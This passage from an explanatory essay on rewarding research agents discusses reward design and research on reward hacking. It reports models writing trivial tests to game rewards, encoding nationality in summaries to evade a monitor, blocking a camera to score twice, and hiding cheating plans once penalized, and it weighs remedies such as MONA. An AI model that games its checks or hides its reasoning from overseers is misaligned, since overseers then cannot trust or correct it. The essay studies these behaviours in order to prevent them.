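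A smaller bonus helps only if the agent can't open many more pages. At 0.005 points per source, opening 200 pages still earns as much as a right answer. Rewarding at most five sources, at 0.05 points each, caps the total bonus at 0.25 points, but an agent that needs two sources would still gain by opening three more. The developer could reward only useful sources, but then someone has to judge which sources are useful, and LLM judges often miss faults in a trace.

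Clear cases of such padding by research agents are hard to find. The closest is probably IGPO in Zhao and colleagues' first setting. It averaged 2.99 searches per question, against 1.72 for the outcome reward, and was no more accurate. It isn't obvious why IGPO led to more searches, since a useless search should earn nothing under it. Some of the extra searches may have been useful, because IGPO was about two points more accurate than the outcome reward on a separate set of 2,000 questions.

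On those 2,000 questions, Zhao and colleagues also measured how many of the supporting documents each agent found and how much its searches overlapped. The GiGPO agent found more of the documents than its untrained counterpart (49.6% against 40.0%), with slightly more overlap. Training on outcomes cut overlap from 7.9% to 4.2%, but it also lowered the share of documents found from 41.7% to 37.2%. An agent trained only on answers may learn to skip evidence it doesn't need to reach the answer.

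*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a much clearer case of gaming. A model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for valid, correct tests and another for code that passed them. It learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second reward easy to get, and its programs did badly on a separate set of proper tests. A research agent that wrote its own checklist could similarly list only facts that were easy to confirm.

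### Learning to hide the reasoning

Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether a model would hide its reasons. A model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, but the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

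The model soon scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor detected almost nothing. The model was conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher it was supposed to accept, it described a small loan and a steady job as reassuring. For an English teacher with identical finances, it stressed how little money she had left each month. When the researchers changed only the nationality on applications, the model's decisions became much less accurate.

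The experiment shows that a reward for results can produce hidden reasoning under a monitor, but it does not show that the penalty caused the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality, and it still used the coded summaries. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

OpenAI researchers reported more direct evidence in March 2025. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks and penalized it when a monitor reading its written reasoning found plans to cheat. When penalized enough, the model stopped writing down the plans but kept cheating. A research agent could likewise learn to stop writing "I'll skip the court rulings" and still skip them. An overseer could see from the search log that the agent had skipped the rulings, but would no longer have its explanation.

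### Rewarding steps that an overseer approves

MONA, the method that gave Farquhar and colleagues' paper its name, aims to stop an agent from learning schemes that run over several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action that leads to the highest total of present and future rewards. A MONA agent learns to choose the action with the highest

*r*(present) + *r*(approval)

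The second term is the overseer's advance estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The action gets no credit for later rewards, so the agent gains nothing by writing easy tests now to earn points later. It can still pursue long projects, but only through steps that look sensible to the overseer.

With MONA, the programming model earned a lower reward in training but wrote programs that did better on the proper tests. The loan model ignored nationality and did about as well as possible without it. In a third experiment, an agent on a simple grid earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the agent learned to obstruct the camera that counted the blocks so that it could score twice.

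The approval must not depend on what happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on how well a frozen model completed the loan task, the coded summaries reappeared. An overseer of a research agent would therefore approve the search for court rulings before seeing what it returned. This suits diligence well because, as under Learned Hand's test, an agent would get full credit for a sensible search that found nothing and lose none for reading the Code first.

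MONA doesn't prevent an agent from gaming a single step. If the overseer approves of every extra page, the agent will keep opening pages. The overseer has to rate stopping above another useless search, which requires a good idea of how much research is enough.

### The cost in capability

An overseer can approve only steps whose value they can see. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this would severely limit an advanced AI. In its example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to email a bolt supplier about the temperature used to temper its steel. The idea may be excellent, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't distinguish it from many similar emails that would achieve nothing. To judge it, the auditor might have to redo much of the work.

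The author expects the problem to be especially bad for actions that gather information, because the reasons for them often lie in hunches built up over the whole project. Research consists largely of such actions. The author thinks the penalty may be zero or even negative for today's systems, but very high for AI that could transform the economy.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can stop an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer wouldn't recognise. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. But they argue that judging a plan is easier than making one, and that an overseer can consult other experts or AI systems. In the grid experiment, even quite inaccurate approval could produce good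 behaviour if the agent could look a few steps ahead. They don't recommend MONA for current systems and would first improve how those systems are monitored.

How much this matters depends on the question. A law librarian can easily see why an agent would look for court rulings on a regulation, but on the superbug question, an overseer might reject the experiment that would settle it.

### Paying for process only when the answer is right

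Zhang, Lv and colleagues' citation reward gives nothing for a wrong answer, which avoids one kind of gaming. The table applies their weights, 0.7 for the answer and 0.3 for the process, to the four cases of careful and careless research. It compares their rule with an outcome reward and with adding the two scores.

| Case | Outcome only | Scores added | Process counts only if right |
|---|---|---|---|
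| Careful and right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful and wrong | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Careless and right | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Careless and wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the last rule, an agent gets no reward for an impressive investigation that ends in a wrong answer, and less reward for a lucky guess than for a well-supported answer. But it also learns nothing from a careful investigation that failed through bad luck, so the rule gives up one of the main benefits of scoring the process.

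The method that gave partial credit for wrong answers did worse than the citation reward in all 16 of Zhang, Lv and colleagues' comparisons. This is weak evidence for rewarding process only when the answer is right, because the two methods also measured process differently. That rule also doesn't stop padding. If each source earned 0.05 points only when the answer was right, an agent with a 90% chance of being right would still gain an average of 0.45 points from ten needless pages. The bonus therefore needs a limit too. The citation reward has one, and it also counts at most 20 cited pages, as a precaution against agents that cite everything they find. The rule also needs a known answer, so it can't help with the open questions for which Ought wanted process supervision.

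### Keeping the score out of training

The other remedy is to score investigations but never reward the agent for the scores. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A monitor that isn't used in training doesn't select for bad behavior it fails to detect, so a good score remains better evidence of good research.

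This also has a drawback. If an audit finds that an agent rarely looks for court rulings, the developer can't simply reward it for doing so. The developer could add training questions on which the court ruling changes the answer, so that an outcome reward teaches the agent to look for it. Even then, some pressure toward pleasing the auditor will remain. A developer who trains 20 versions of an agent and releases the one with the best audit score is also selecting for whatever pleases the auditor, although choosing once among 20 versions creates far less pressure than adjusting the agent after every attempt.

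A developer could also base the reward on facts that the program records, such as whether the agent opened the order it cites, and use the agent's written reasoning only for audits. The agent might still learn to open the order without using it, but it would have no direct incentive to disguise its reasoning.
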